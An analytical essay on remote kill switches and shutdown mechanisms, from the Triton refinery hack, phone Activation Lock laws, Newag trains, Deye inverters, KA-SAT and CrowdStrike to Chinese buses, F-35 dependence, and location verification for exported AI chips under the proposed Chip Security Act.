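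After the discovery, Petro Rabigh's security staff changed passwords and began sending login codes to employees' phones. The hackers tried to keep their access by changing the phone numbers in the company's contact lists so that they would receive the codes. The plant stayed shut for more than a week.

Suspicion first fell on Iran, a rival of Saudi Arabia, and investigators found signs that a group linked to the Iranian government had probed the company's networks. In October 2018 FireEye instead linked the attack with "high confidence" to a state research institute in Moscow, but said it had no specific evidence that the institute built Triton itself. The US Treasury sanctioned the institute in 2020, and in 2022 the Justice Department made public its charges against one of the institute's employees.

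Triton shows that a shutdown mechanism can itself become a target, but Petro Rabigh would not have been safer without one. The hackers would still have reached the control system, and there would have been no automatic safeguard against an explosion. The relevant alternative is a safety system that is harder to reach. The hackers entered the office network through a poorly configured firewall. Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* says that they reached the safety system through the control system, to which somebody had connected it. They could rewrite only the controllers that staff had left in "program" mode, a setting on a physical key switch. Keeping the safety system on a separate network and switching the controllers out of "program" mode might well have stopped the hackers without giving up any of the protection.

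### Locks on stolen phones

Apple introduced Activation Lock in September 2013. A thief can erase an iPhone, but nobody can use it again until Apple's servers activate it, which requires the owner's password. In September 2026 London police waded into a pond to retrieve six phones that a suspect had wrapped in foil to hinder tracking. Foil blocks the phone's signal but doesn't defeat the lock, because whoever buys the phone will want to connect it.

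Minnesota passed the first US "kill switch" law in 2014, covering phones made from July 2015 onward. The State of Minnesota's *Minnesota Statutes 2025* (2025) lets a manufacturer comply with the law by selling a phone that can download a free anti-theft feature. MPR News' *Will the “kill switch” cellphone law help Minnesotas?* (2014) quoted a critic at The Verge who called the law toothless.

California's law, which applied from the same date, was stricter. The State of California's *2017 California Code* (2017) requires a phone to prompt its owner to turn on a lock that survives a factory reset. Only the owner, or someone the owner has chosen, can refuse the lock or turn it off later. The owner must also be able to undo the lock, and a locked phone must still be able to call the emergency services. A government agency that wants to use the feature to cut off someone's service must comply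 with a separate state law that restricts such interruptions.

The case for making the lock so common is that a thief usually can't tell whether a particular phone has one, so every additional lock lowers the expected value of stealing any phone. Industry groups opposed the bill, saying that it would remove customers' choice and that there was no proof it would deter more theft than existing measures. Sixteen companies, including Apple, Google and Samsung, had already promised to offer a free lock on all new models by the same date, according to the California Assembly Committee on Business, Professions and Consumer Protection's *SB 962* (2014). The law therefore helped only where a phone's maker would have broken the promise or its owner would not have turned on the lock without a prompt.

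Officials soon announced large falls in theft. *Cell phone thefts down sharply in SF, NY, London* reports that between January 2013 and December 2014, iPhone robberies fell by 25% in New York and 40% in San Francisco, while robberies of all mobile phones fell by 16% and 27% respectively. *Smartphone thefts down following arrival of "kill switch"* (Greenberg, 2015) reports that London's monthly average of phone thefts halved after September 2013.

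These figures don't measure the effect of the Minnesota and California laws, which had not yet come into force. They are also weaker evidence for Apple's lock than they look, because the officials who published them had campaigned for kill switches and other crime was falling too. CIO's *Drop in smartphone thefts after kill-switch introduction* (2015) reports that robberies and thefts of all kinds fell by 22% in San Francisco, while those involving smartphones fell by 27%. The 22% includes smartphone thefts, so other thefts fell by less. If smartphone thefts made up half the total, for example, other thefts fell by 17%. More police may also have helped. San Francisco's transit agency reported a 77% drop in smartphone thefts after a federal grant of $1 million paid for extra patrols.

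The best evidence that the lock itself mattered comes from comparing iPhones with phones that didn't have it. In the first five months of 2014, iPhone thefts in New York fell by 19% while Samsung thefts rose by over 40%, as The Georgia Straight reported. Extra patrols or a general fall in crime should have reduced both. Eric Schneiderman, New York's attorney general, concluded that thieves had learned to choose phones without a kill switch, according to WBUR's *iPhone Kill Switch Reducing Theft* (2014). Rising sales of Samsung phones might explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. The figures also mean that some thefts shifted from iPhone owners to Samsung owners. This shift was much smaller in London, where iPhone thefts fell by 24% within months and Samsung thefts rose by only 3%, according to IBTimes UK's *Apple Kill Switch Makes Stolen iPhones Unsellable Worldwide* (2026).

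The early success in London did not last. Phone thefts and robberies there rose from about 67,000 in 2023 to about 81,000 in 2024, according to police data in The Independent's *Stop releasing phone thieves who reoffend, Met police chief urges courts* (2026). The city's mayor, Khan, wrote in *Phone thieves are losing their grip on London* that four in five stolen phones were iPhones, which had had a lock for more than a decade. Somebody had evidently found ways around it. LBC's *'You need to give up'* reported in June 2026 that about 80% of the phones stolen in London had been going back into use abroad. Sir Mark Rowley, head of the Metropolitan Police, blamed security flaws.

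Apple strengthened its protections in 2026 and turned them on by default, and Rowley said the share of stolen phones that came back into use fell to 20% or less. A drop that large could make phone theft unprofitable. Suppose a gang can sell a working phone for £600 and the parts of a locked one for £100. It gets an average of £500 per phone if 80% end up working, but £200 if only 20% do. LBC's *Force tech giants to make stolen phones 'unusable bricks'* reports that Snapchat adverts offered children up to £380 to steal an iPhone. At the invented resale prices above, a gang that paid £380 would go from a profit of £120 per phone to a loss of £180.

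Thefts have fallen since, but it isn't clear how much of the fall is due to Apple. The Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026) gives 39,793 offences for January to August 2026, down 19% from the same months of 2025. Offences had already fallen by 12% in 2025, when the police were cracking down with drones and fast electric bikes. Earlier police figures put the fall for January to May 2026 at 20.6%, which implies a fall of only about 16% for June to August. So there is no sign yet that the decline sped up after the police announced Apple's changes in June. The headline's "four-year low" also seems overstated, since the 3,963 offences in August 2026 were about 20% more than in August 2022.

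Thieves are adapting again. The police say some now pose as trusted organisations to trick victims into giving up their passwords, and others use threats. Rowley expects gangs to break up more phones for parts, which is less profitable. A drawback of letting owners turn off a lock is that thieves have a reason to pressure them, though they have to repeat the effort for every phone.

### What a remote, mandated switch could keep

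A law can require a kill switch without giving anyone but the owner control of it. California required phone manufacturers to install a lock, but the owner controls it and the state has no key. This approach works against thieves because the owner wants the lock to work. It can't work when the authorities want to stop the owner, because someone else must then be able to operate the switch.

The permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock on nuclear weapons, is the closest precedent for a kill switch in exported technology, because it lets the United States lock a weapon on an ally's aircraft. But the United States also owns the weapon and posts guards beside it. A company that sells a machine abroad normally has no guard there, and the customer can study the lock for as long as they like. A tamper-resistant design could preserve some of the PAL's protection at extra cost, but it would be hard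 to preserve the threat of arrest that anyone opening up a nuclear weapon faces.

A remote switch also loses most of the benefit of physical keys. A government could require someone at the site to turn a key before a remote command takes effect. That would have made a hack like Triton harder, but it would also let staff block a shutdown by not turning the key, so the switch would be useless against a hostile owner.

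Apple's Activation Lock is the best evidence that a remote switch need not be dangerous. A thief who learns one owner's password gains control of only that owner's devices, although Apple's servers remain a central point of attack. A mandated switch could likewise use a different code for each device. But an authority that wanted to stop thousands of devices within minutes would need quick access to thousands of codes, and anyone who broke into the authority's system could use those codes too.

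For a shutdown mechanism to work, stopping must also be safer than continuing. A refinery usually has a safe way to shut down, and a locked phone in California can still call for help. A switch could likewise leave safety functions running in some equipment, but it could not safely stop a machine that keeps a patient alive. The same condition applies to the remote controls that suppliers keep in connected equipment and to proposals to shut down AI services.

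Regular testing is probably the easiest feature to keep. Some PALs accept a training code, which gives a useful response in an exercise without unlocking the weapon. A remote switch could have a similar code to check that commands arrive and that the device recognises them. This check would not prove the device stops, so somebody would sometimes have to turn real equipment off. Customers would object to the interruptions, and officials would be tempted to test less often. In the valve example, testing every ten years rather than every year made a failure ten times as likely.

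## What happens when a supplier or a foreign state holds the switch?

Many manufacturers could remotely stop the buses or solar power systems they sell, though hardly any list a kill switch among the features. They usually keep a management channel, a data link through which they read fault reports, change settings and install software. Like Apple's power to reprogram iPhones, this channel can work as a kill switch even if nobody built it as one. Sometimes changing a setting is enough, such as cutting a battery's output to zero.

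Suppliers have used such powers against thieves and, it seems, against their own customers. Hackers have used them too. One American company accidentally disabled far more machines than any of these deliberate uses did.

### Stolen tractors and locked-out customers

In spring 2022 Russian troops emptied a John Deere dealership in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine. Farm Equipment, a trade magazine, reported that they stole 27 machines worth almost $5 million and that GPS signals placed equipment in a village in Chechnya. According to CNN, which broke the story, the thieves moved the machines more than 700 miles but could not use them because somebody had locked them remotely. Farm Equipment reported that the dealership locked them.

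The story comes from one Ukrainian businessman, and DW pointed out that CNN did not name him. If he was right, the lock worked as its defenders would want, because the dealership used it against thieves and no paying customer lost anything. The benefit was limited, since the dealer did not get the machines back and the thieves could still sell them for parts. A farmer who buys a tractor with the same lock has to trust whoever can activate the lock.

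Customers of the Polish train manufacturer Newag seem to have had less reason to trust it. In 2022 several Newag trains belonging to Lower Silesian Railways, a regional operator, would not start. The operator had sent them for maintenance to SPS, an independent workshop, which found nothing mechanically wrong. Boing Boing (2023) reports that the operator ran short of trains and had to crowd passengers into fewer carriages. The dispute that followed involved 11 trains, according to Railway Technology.

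SPS hired Dragon Sector, a group of Polish hackers, who spent two months examining the trains' software. They reported that the software locked a train if another company had serviced it or if it had stood still for too long. RAILTARGET reports that another function would have stopped a train after a million kilometres, and that SPS accuses Newag of storing in the software locations where trains were not supposed to run. According to Railway Supply, Dragon Sector said it was confident that Newag had acted deliberately.

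Newag calls this slander and part of a competitors' smear campaign, according to The Tech Tribune's *Polish Hackers Fix Sabotaged Trains, Face Lawsuits from Railway Giant Newag*. The company sued SPS and Dragon Sector in Warsaw for defamation and copyright infringement. Krechetov and Savenkova (2024), in *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*, put the claim at €1.37 million and reported that SPS was preparing a counterclaim for the time the trains stood idle. Newag also warned that the hackers' repairs might have made the trains unsafe. But Newag concedes in its lawsuit that the hackers did not modify the software in the trains' controllers, according to an article on mjd.id.au (2024).

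That concession weakens the safety warning, and RAILTARGET says other operators reported similar experiences. The evidence against Newag is therefore fairly strong, although Dragon Sector was working for a company that competes with Newag for repairs. If Dragon Sector's findings are right, disconnecting the trains from the internet would not have protected the operator, because the conditions that triggered the lock were already in the software.

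Disconnecting from the internet apparently helped some owners of solar inverters from the Chinese manufacturer Deye. Inverters turn the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that homes and power grids use. In November 2024, Deye inverters in the United States stopped working and displayed a message telling owners to contact a dealer. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* reported that only units without an internet connection would keep working.

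The cause seems to have been a dispute over sales rights. The American company Sol-Ark sells inverters that contain Deye's hardware and software. It said the disabled units carried Deye's own brand and that sellers had brought them into the US without authorisation. EG4 Electronics (2024), a competitor, noted that the messages on the screens referred to exclusivity agreements. Sol-Ark said it had no control over Deye's actions and offered the owners discounted replacements.

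Deye gave a different explanation in heise online's *Photovoltaics*. It said that only a few inverters had displayed the message and that nobody had remotely controlled them. According to Deye, the devices regularly check whether they are authorised, and these had failed because they lacked an American safety certificate. Uncertified inverters can be dangerous, so Deye may have had a safety reason, but that would not explain the messages about exclusivity. Its denial of remote control also means little, because an automatic check that stops a device is a shutdown mechanism even if no employee presses a button. If only connected units stopped, the check probably relied on Deye's servers.

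### Hackers in the management channel

Outsiders might have been able to send commands to Deye's inverters too. *60 Hurts per Second*, by the security company Bitdefender, described flaws in the online platforms that Deye and another Chinese company, Solarman, use to manage solar equipment. The equipment had a combined capacity of 195 gigawatts (GW), about a fifth of the world's solar power. That is less than half of average American demand, and solar panels rarely produce at full capacity, so Bitdefender is wrong to claim that it could run the entire United States. Still, an attacker could cause trouble by controlling far less than 195 GW.

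In February 2022 hackers did use a management channel to disable equipment on a large scale. Their target was KA-SAT, a satellite network that provides broadband in Europe, and they struck as Russia began its full invasion of Ukraine. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the owner's account, explains how they did it:

1. They entered through a badly configured virtual private network (VPN).
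2. They moved through the trusted management network to the part from which staff operate the satellite service.
3. They sent commands to a large number of home modems at once, which overwrote important data in the modems' memory and left them unable to connect.

Viasat calls these "legitimate" management commands, meaning the kind its own staff could send. It found no evidence that the hackers had tampered with the firmware or used the normal update process, so a well-guarded signing key for updates would not have been enough to stop them. According to *Reviewing the 2022 KA SAT incident and implications for distributed communication environments*, Viasat and the security company SentinelOne both blamed malware called AcidRain for disabling some of the modems.

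Tens of thousands of modems went offline, including most of those active in Ukraine. A factory reset could restore them, but replacing them was often quicker, and Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 new ones by the end of March. The same review cites reports of serious disruption to Ukrainian military communications. Steinbrecher's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)* lists press reports in which US officials blamed the Russian military.

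The attack also reached Germany, where the wind turbine manufacturer Enercon used the satellite to monitor and control its machines. Aerospace America reports that a fifth of Enercon's German turbines became inaccessible, possibly as an unintended side effect. About 5,800 turbines across central Europe lost their connection but kept generating electricity because each could run automatically. Equipment that works without its management channel is much safer against this kind of attack, but it also prevents a supplier from stopping a customer by cutting the connection.

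### The CrowdStrike update

The largest of these shutdowns was caused by a supplier's mistake, not an attacker. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells a program that runs in the core of Windows and looks for signs of intrusion. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a new file describing suspicious behaviour. The file made the program try to read a 21st input value when there were only 20, which crashed Windows.

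CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then many computers were crashing every time they started, so they could not download the fix, and staff had to repair them by hand. Microsoft estimated that the file had crashed 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments and operations. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

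Customers may still be safer with CrowdStrike despite these losses, because its software also prevents intrusions and needs quick updates to detect new ones. The company could have kept updates fast and mostly safe by sending the file to a small group of machines first, and it has since adopted staged releases. An emergency kill switch for thousands of devices could not easily be staged this way, because the delay would defeat its purpose.

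### Suspicions about Chinese inverters and buses

Several Western governments fear that China could deliberately cause the kind of disruption that CrowdStrike caused by accident. In May 2025 Reuters reported, in an article carried by TechCentral, that US experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters. They had also found them, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. Power companies typically use firewalls to stop inverters from communicating directly with China, but an undocumented radio could bypass those firewalls.

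Two anonymous people were the only sources for the discovery. They did not identify the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found, and Reuters could not determine how many inverters and batteries the experts had examined. The US energy department said that undocumented functions might not be malicious, but that buyers needed to know about them. Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called the Reuters article "short on fact and long on innuendo". That seems fair, because the public has only anonymous testimony that the radios exist and no evidence of what they were for.

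However, a saboteur might not need a secret radio. Christoph Podewils of the European Solar Manufacturing Council told DW that "all inverter companies, they do have something like a kill switch". The council's members compete with Chinese manufacturers, but the Deye case supports his claim. Chinese law also requires companies to cooperate with the intelligence services, so an ordinary maintenance channel could be enough if the government decided to use it.

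The damage an attacker could do by switching off solar inverters depends on the time of day. Experts told Reuters that control over 3 to 4 GW could cause widespread disruption in Europe, where the council estimates that Chinese-made inverters serve more than 200 GW of solar capacity. If those panels were producing 100 GW on a sunny afternoon, an attacker would have to switch off only 3 or 4% of that output, but at night there would be no output to switch off.

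Electric buses have been examined more carefully. In 2025 Ruter, the public transport authority in Oslo, tested a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch manufacturer VDL inside a mountain, where no outside signal could reach them. The VDL bus could not receive software over the air. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong had direct digital access to each of its buses for updates and diagnostics, and could reach the control system for the battery and power supply through a Romanian SIM card. Yutong could therefore, in theory, stop the bus.

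Ruter confirmed that the connection existed and identified what it reached. It did not report using the connection to stop a bus, and it said that nobody could drive the bus remotely. electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) notes that the systems were less well concealed than one would expect of a hidden backdoor. The bus's critical functions were reachable by only one route, which Ruter could easily isolate. Ruter also began to delay incoming signals so that it could inspect updates before they reached the bus.

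Yutong says remote control is technically impossible. In Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company says it sends updates only with the operator's approval, and that they affect comfort, displays and diagnostics but not vehicle control. These claims are hard to reconcile with Ruter's finding about the power supply, though a company could have a technical connection and a policy of never using it to control the vehicle.

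Officials in Denmark and Britain looked into their own Yutong buses after the Norwegian test. The Danish operator Movia told Fortune (2025) that advisers from the University of South-Eastern Norway had since presented findings that neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of the bus. They also said the problem affected any vehicle with similar electronics, not just Chinese ones. Their finding need not contradict Ruter's, because stopping a bus requires much less than taking control of it.

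### Europe's doubts about the F-35

American equipment has attracted the same suspicion. In March 2025 the United States briefly stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine, and European politicians began to ask whether it could also ground the F-35 fighter jets it had sold to their air forces. The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme said the jet had no kill switch, and nobody has publicly shown that it has one. Belgium's chief of defence also said the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft.

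Still, F-35 operators do depend on the United States. They get software updates from it and draw spare parts from a shared international stock that the Pentagon controls. They also rely on American facilities for much of their mission data, the files that help the aircraft recognise enemy radars and missiles. An F-35 without new data could still fly, but would become more vulnerable as the enemy changed its equipment. If parts stopped arriving, more and more of the fleet would stay on the ground.

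### The symmetry argument

In July 2026 the US telecommunications regulator, the FCC, effectively barred new models of foreign-made inverters from the American market. The security assessment in its notice warned that weaknesses in connected inverters "could enable foreign firms to turn off the inverters" (FCC, 2026). The FCC acted on this possibility, although the assessment did not claim that any foreign firm had turned off inverters to attack the grid.

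Critics of mandated kill switches point out that if Americans have good reason not to buy Chinese inverters that could be turned off from abroad, other countries have the same reason not to buy American exports with a switch that Washington requires. The case against the American product might even be stronger, since its buyers could cite a law rather than an anonymous report about radios. China has already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its chips, but it is inconsistent too. Agence Europe's *European Commission's decision to exclude suppliers of photovoltaic panel inverters* reports that it condemned European limits on Chinese inverters as discriminatory.

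A buyer has to trust the supplier country's future governments as well as its current one. An air force expects to use a fighter for decades, but the worries about the F-35 arose within weeks of a change in American policy. Buyers still care who holds the switch. Denmark has much better reasons to trust the United States than to trust China, and American courts and elections provide some protection against abuse. But many customers for American technology are not allies.

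Defenders of export controls can also reply that suppliers already have this power, and that a kill switch only makes an existing dependence visible. A country that depends on American parts, updates and cloud services can lose them without any special switch. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, apparently because of European sanctions. It restored them within days, after Nayara went to court.

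A kill switch gives a supplier less additional power than critics sometimes suggest, particularly over cloud services, which the provider can already stop almost at once. It adds more power over physical equipment. The United States cut off spare parts for Iran's F-14 fighters after the 1979 revolution, but Iran kept some of them flying for decades by stripping others and finding parts elsewhere. A remote switch could have grounded all of them in a day. A switch also creates a danger that a parts embargo does not, because a hacker who steals its credentials can use it against the buyer.

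### Whether buyers turn away

The European Union has gone furthest in acting on its fears about inverters, but it started with new projects. S&P Global's *EU PV, storage inverter funding ban could reflect shift toward clean energy* (2026) reports that the European Commission barred EU-funded projects from using inverters from high-risk countries. The rule was to apply to grid-connected projects from November 2026 and to off-grid ones from April 2027. A Commission spokesperson said its risk assessments had confirmed threats including a remote shutdown that causes countrywide blackouts. Outsiders can't fully check this because the assessment relied partly on classified evidence from member states, according to Antena 3's *UE va interzice o componentă cheie din sistemele fotovoltaice, fabricată în China*.

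Switching suppliers should be fairly cheap. Inverters make up about 5% of the cost of a large solar installation, and the Commission estimated that the switch would raise the total by less than 2% (Euronews, 2026). Investors and the renewable energy industry still asked for a delay, and the Commission refused (Euronews, *EU rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters*, 2026). But the more than 200 GW of capacity that already uses Chinese-made inverters stays in place, according to Reuters.

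Lithuania chose a narrower response. It banned remote access from China to the management systems of solar, wind and storage facilities, as pv magazine's *EU moves to restrict funding for projects using inverters from high-risk suppliers* (2026) notes. The ban covers equipment already installed, without requiring owners to replace it. It would not stop a lock like the one Dragon Sector described in Newag's trains, or an undocumented radio.

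The American rules are harder to interpret as a reaction to remote switches. They cover inverters from every foreign country, including allies. In August 2026 the regulator narrowed them to inverters that can feed the grid, as Mondaq's *FCC Substantially Revises Covered List Restrictions On Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* explains. That change fits a concern about blackouts. But manufacturers could win an exemption by committing to produce in the United States rather than by proving that their products were secure, according to *It Happened*, an analysis by the law firm Stoel Rives. Already approved models may stay on sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026). Industrial policy probably explains much of the rules' design.

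Bus operators have been slower to drop Chinese suppliers. The chairman of the Norwegian parliament's transport committee called for a halt to purchases of Chinese buses, but MojaNorwegia reported that Norway already had 1,268 on order. Ruter kept its Chinese buses and restricted their network connections.

Governments are divided over buying the F-35. Portugal's defence minister cited American unpredictability when he questioned whether to buy it, and Spain chose a European aircraft in 2025, though it also wanted to spend its defence budget in Europe. In October 2025 Denmark announced that it would buy 16 more F-35s, while President Trump was openly demanding Greenland, part of the Danish kingdom. Denmark already flew the F-35, and no European manufacturer offered a comparable stealth fighter.

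Distrust therefore seems to hurt a supplier much more when customers can replace its product cheaply, as with inverters, than when they can't. These cases may understate the effect of a mandated switch, because the buyers were reacting to a maintenance channel or to a switch that the seller denied existed. None of them had to decide whether to buy a machine that a foreign government had openly required to have a switch.

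## Is checking the location of exported AI chips a backdoor?

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require exporters of American AI chips to check where their most advanced chips are after delivery. This is a milder requirement than a remote switch. In the best-known method, the chip answers a signal and a server uses the delay to calculate how far away the chip could be. The lobby group CAIS Action Fund, in a publication also titled *The Chip Security Act*, says that it agrees with Nvidia's slogan against backdoors, kill switches and spyware, and that the bill requires none of them.

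### Estimates of smuggling

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers keep getting them in. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user (*Should We Track AI Chips?*). Each sale is an opportunity to divert it. Kondi (2026) traced some of the routes in *Covert Compute*, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

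Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives a similar central estimate of 466,000, but with a wide range, from 211,000 to almost 1.1 million. Epoch AI estimates that these chips have about as much computing power as 660,000 of Nvidia's H100s, or roughly a third of China's total.

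Epoch estimated the total in two ways. It added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press reports, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. It also multiplied the number of Chinese dealers in restricted chips by the amount each might sell. The biggest uncertainty is what share of diversion is detected. Epoch's central guess was 25%, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion, with a range of 10% to 80%. The same known cases imply eight times as much smuggling at 10% as at 80%.

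Other estimates are broadly similar, but they aren't independent. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, and Epoch gives the range of that estimate as 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch borrowed part of its method from CNAS, and a later estimate by the newsletter ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure. Trade statistics provide a more independent check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Countries often record the same trade differently, so this gap isn't proof of smuggling.

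Nvidia calls smuggling "a nonfactor". In The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*, a spokesperson says that the diversion found in recent court cases came to less than half of one per cent. That figure excludes any diversion that hasn't come before the courts. But China could also buy American chips legally. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of the H200, the main chip concerned. If sales on that scale went ahead, stopping smugglers would do much less to limit China's computing power.

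The case of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, shows why officials want better information. Epoch cites a press investigation that found Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said his company "counted every one", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. A reliable location check on each chip could settle whether about 50,000 are missing.

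### Timing a chip's reply

No signal can travel faster than light, so the time a chip takes to answer limits how far away it can be. A timing check works as follows:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends back the signature.
3. The server checks the signature with the matching public key and measures how long the reply took.
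4. The server converts that time into a maximum distance.

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond (ms) in optical fibre. The signal has to go there and back, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 km of distance:

maximum distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a chip is meant to be in Singapore. If a landmark server there gets a signed reply from the chip within 5 ms, the chip can't be more than 500 km away. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 ms even over a perfectly straight cable.

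A smuggler can add delay to a chip's reply but can't remove it, so the chip can look further away than it is but never closer. This makes timing much harder to fake than an internet address. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips at addresses that appeared to be in China. According to The Vanguard USA, Lava warned that a proxy server could make chips elsewhere appear to be there. A proxy could also make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Singapore, but it could not get the chip's reply back to Singapore in 5 ms.

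A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location than a fast one, because the chip might be in China or in Singapore behind a congested network. An honest owner can try again, since one fast reply proves that the chip is nearby. Repeated slow replies are a reason to investigate, but they don't prove smuggling. The method is also less useful near China's borders. For example, a 5 ms limit around Hanoi would include part of southern China.

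If replies from chips that haven't been smuggled are not reliably fast, the server has to accept slower ones, and each extra millisecond lets a smuggler hide a chip about 100 km farther away. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a 5G radio in the same package as the chip, so that its replies avoid the owner's software and the public internet. In the paper's simulation, the server could reject every reply relayed from 300 km away with a fast 5G service, but with ordinary 5G the relay had to be 2,000 km away before the server could reject every reply.

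The simulation had one device on an otherwise idle network, so performance might be worse at a real site. The design also requires new chips and a private 5G cell at each approved site, run by someone other than the chips' owner. A software-only version would be much cheaper and could cost less than $1 million, according to IAPS's 2024 think-tank paper *Location Verification for AI Chips*. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that a firmware update might be enough to add it.

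### Copied keys and disconnected chips

Without a signature, a smuggler could move the chip to Shenzhen and leave an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer in its place. If the chip has to sign the answer, that computer must forward the random number to the chip and wait at least 26 ms for the reply. But if the smuggler can copy the private key out of the chip, the computer in Singapore can sign the number itself and pass the test.

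Nvidia's chips already contain keys for attestation, a procedure in which a device proves what it is and which software it is running. Nvidia did not design the protection around these keys to withstand advanced attacks by someone who has the chip. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, suggest that such a person might be able to extract a key with a focused ion beam or a laser microscope.

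Academic researchers showed in 2025 that someone with physical access to a machine can sometimes extract such keys with much cheaper equipment. In two attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, they put a device between a server's processor and its memory, recorded the encrypted data passing between the two, and recovered attestation keys from Intel processors. Anyone with one of these keys could make an unprotected machine look secure.

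The same method might not work on Nvidia's AI chips, whose main memory is inside the package, where it is harder to tap. The attacks are still a good reason not to assume that a chip's key will stay secret for years in a building a smuggler controls.

If every chip has its own key, a smuggler with 10,000 chips would have to copy 10,000 keys, whereas the master key in Ozzie's Clear proposal could open every phone from one manufacturer. The landmark servers need only the public keys, so a thief who broke into them couldn't use the stolen keys to sign for a chip.

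Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences rather than by keys. Their program makes different parts of a chip race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it varies from one chip to another. In a test on 24 H200s, the program identified the right chip 98.8% of the time from a single run, and every time from the better of two runs.

That result is promising for identifying chips but not yet for locating them, because each run took about 2.9 seconds. If the running time varied by only 1%, it would vary by 29 ms, more than the 26 ms that would reveal a chip in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel acknowledge that an inconsistent running time would help a smuggler. They also note that overclocking, or running a chip faster than its normal speed, could leave time for the signal to travel farther.

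Disconnecting the chip is a much easier way to defeat any of these checks. The server can then detect only that the chip has stopped responding, not where it is. A few chips might stop responding because they broke down, but it would be hard to explain why several thousand from one customer had done so. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the Commerce Department bureau that enforces the controls as extremely short of resources, so a list of customers worth investigating could save it a lot of work.

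### Timing checks compared with inspections

Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published a CSET study of location checks in October 2026. They assessed inventory software, inspections (in person, by post and by video), and three ways of locating a chip electronically: satellite positioning, the networks the chip connects to, and timing. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only timing checks and in-person inspections met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

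The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips each method would find per dollar. In-person inspections did not find more in any scenario, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on one particular choice of numbers. But all the scenarios came from the same model, so running more of them can't correct a mistake in how it represents smugglers. Smugglers might, for example, learn to copy keys faster than they can in the model.

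Feldgoise told Tavenner that timing has "serious limitations" and recommended inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results. He expects location checks to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but he said nobody can know exactly how much smuggling the extra cost would deter.

Inspections also have weaknesses. In written testimony to a House committee, Gregory Allen quoted a press investigation into smugglers who learned of an inspection in advance. They copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and put the copies on other machines. A check that relies on a key inside the chip would expose a copied label. But inspectors can visit a data centre with no internet connection, where a timing check wouldn't work.

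Even a perfect location check shows only where a chip is, not who is using it. A critic writing for Tech Policy Press in 2025 pointed out that a chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Chinese developers have also rented restricted chips in overseas data centres. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on such rentals, but a timing check can't enforce it because the rented chips are where they are supposed to be.

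US agents have also tracked chips without altering them, by hiding tracking devices in some shipments, according to Fortune (2025). This adds no risk for ordinary customers, but it works only when investigators already suspect a shipment. The extra benefit of a location check would come mostly from detecting diversions that nobody suspected and chips moved long after delivery.

### The Chip Security Act

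Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that it would have required advanced chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, such as periodic location checks. Exporters would have had to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The Senate bill would also have ordered a study of additional measures, including ways to modify how illegally acquired chips work, which could include disabling them.

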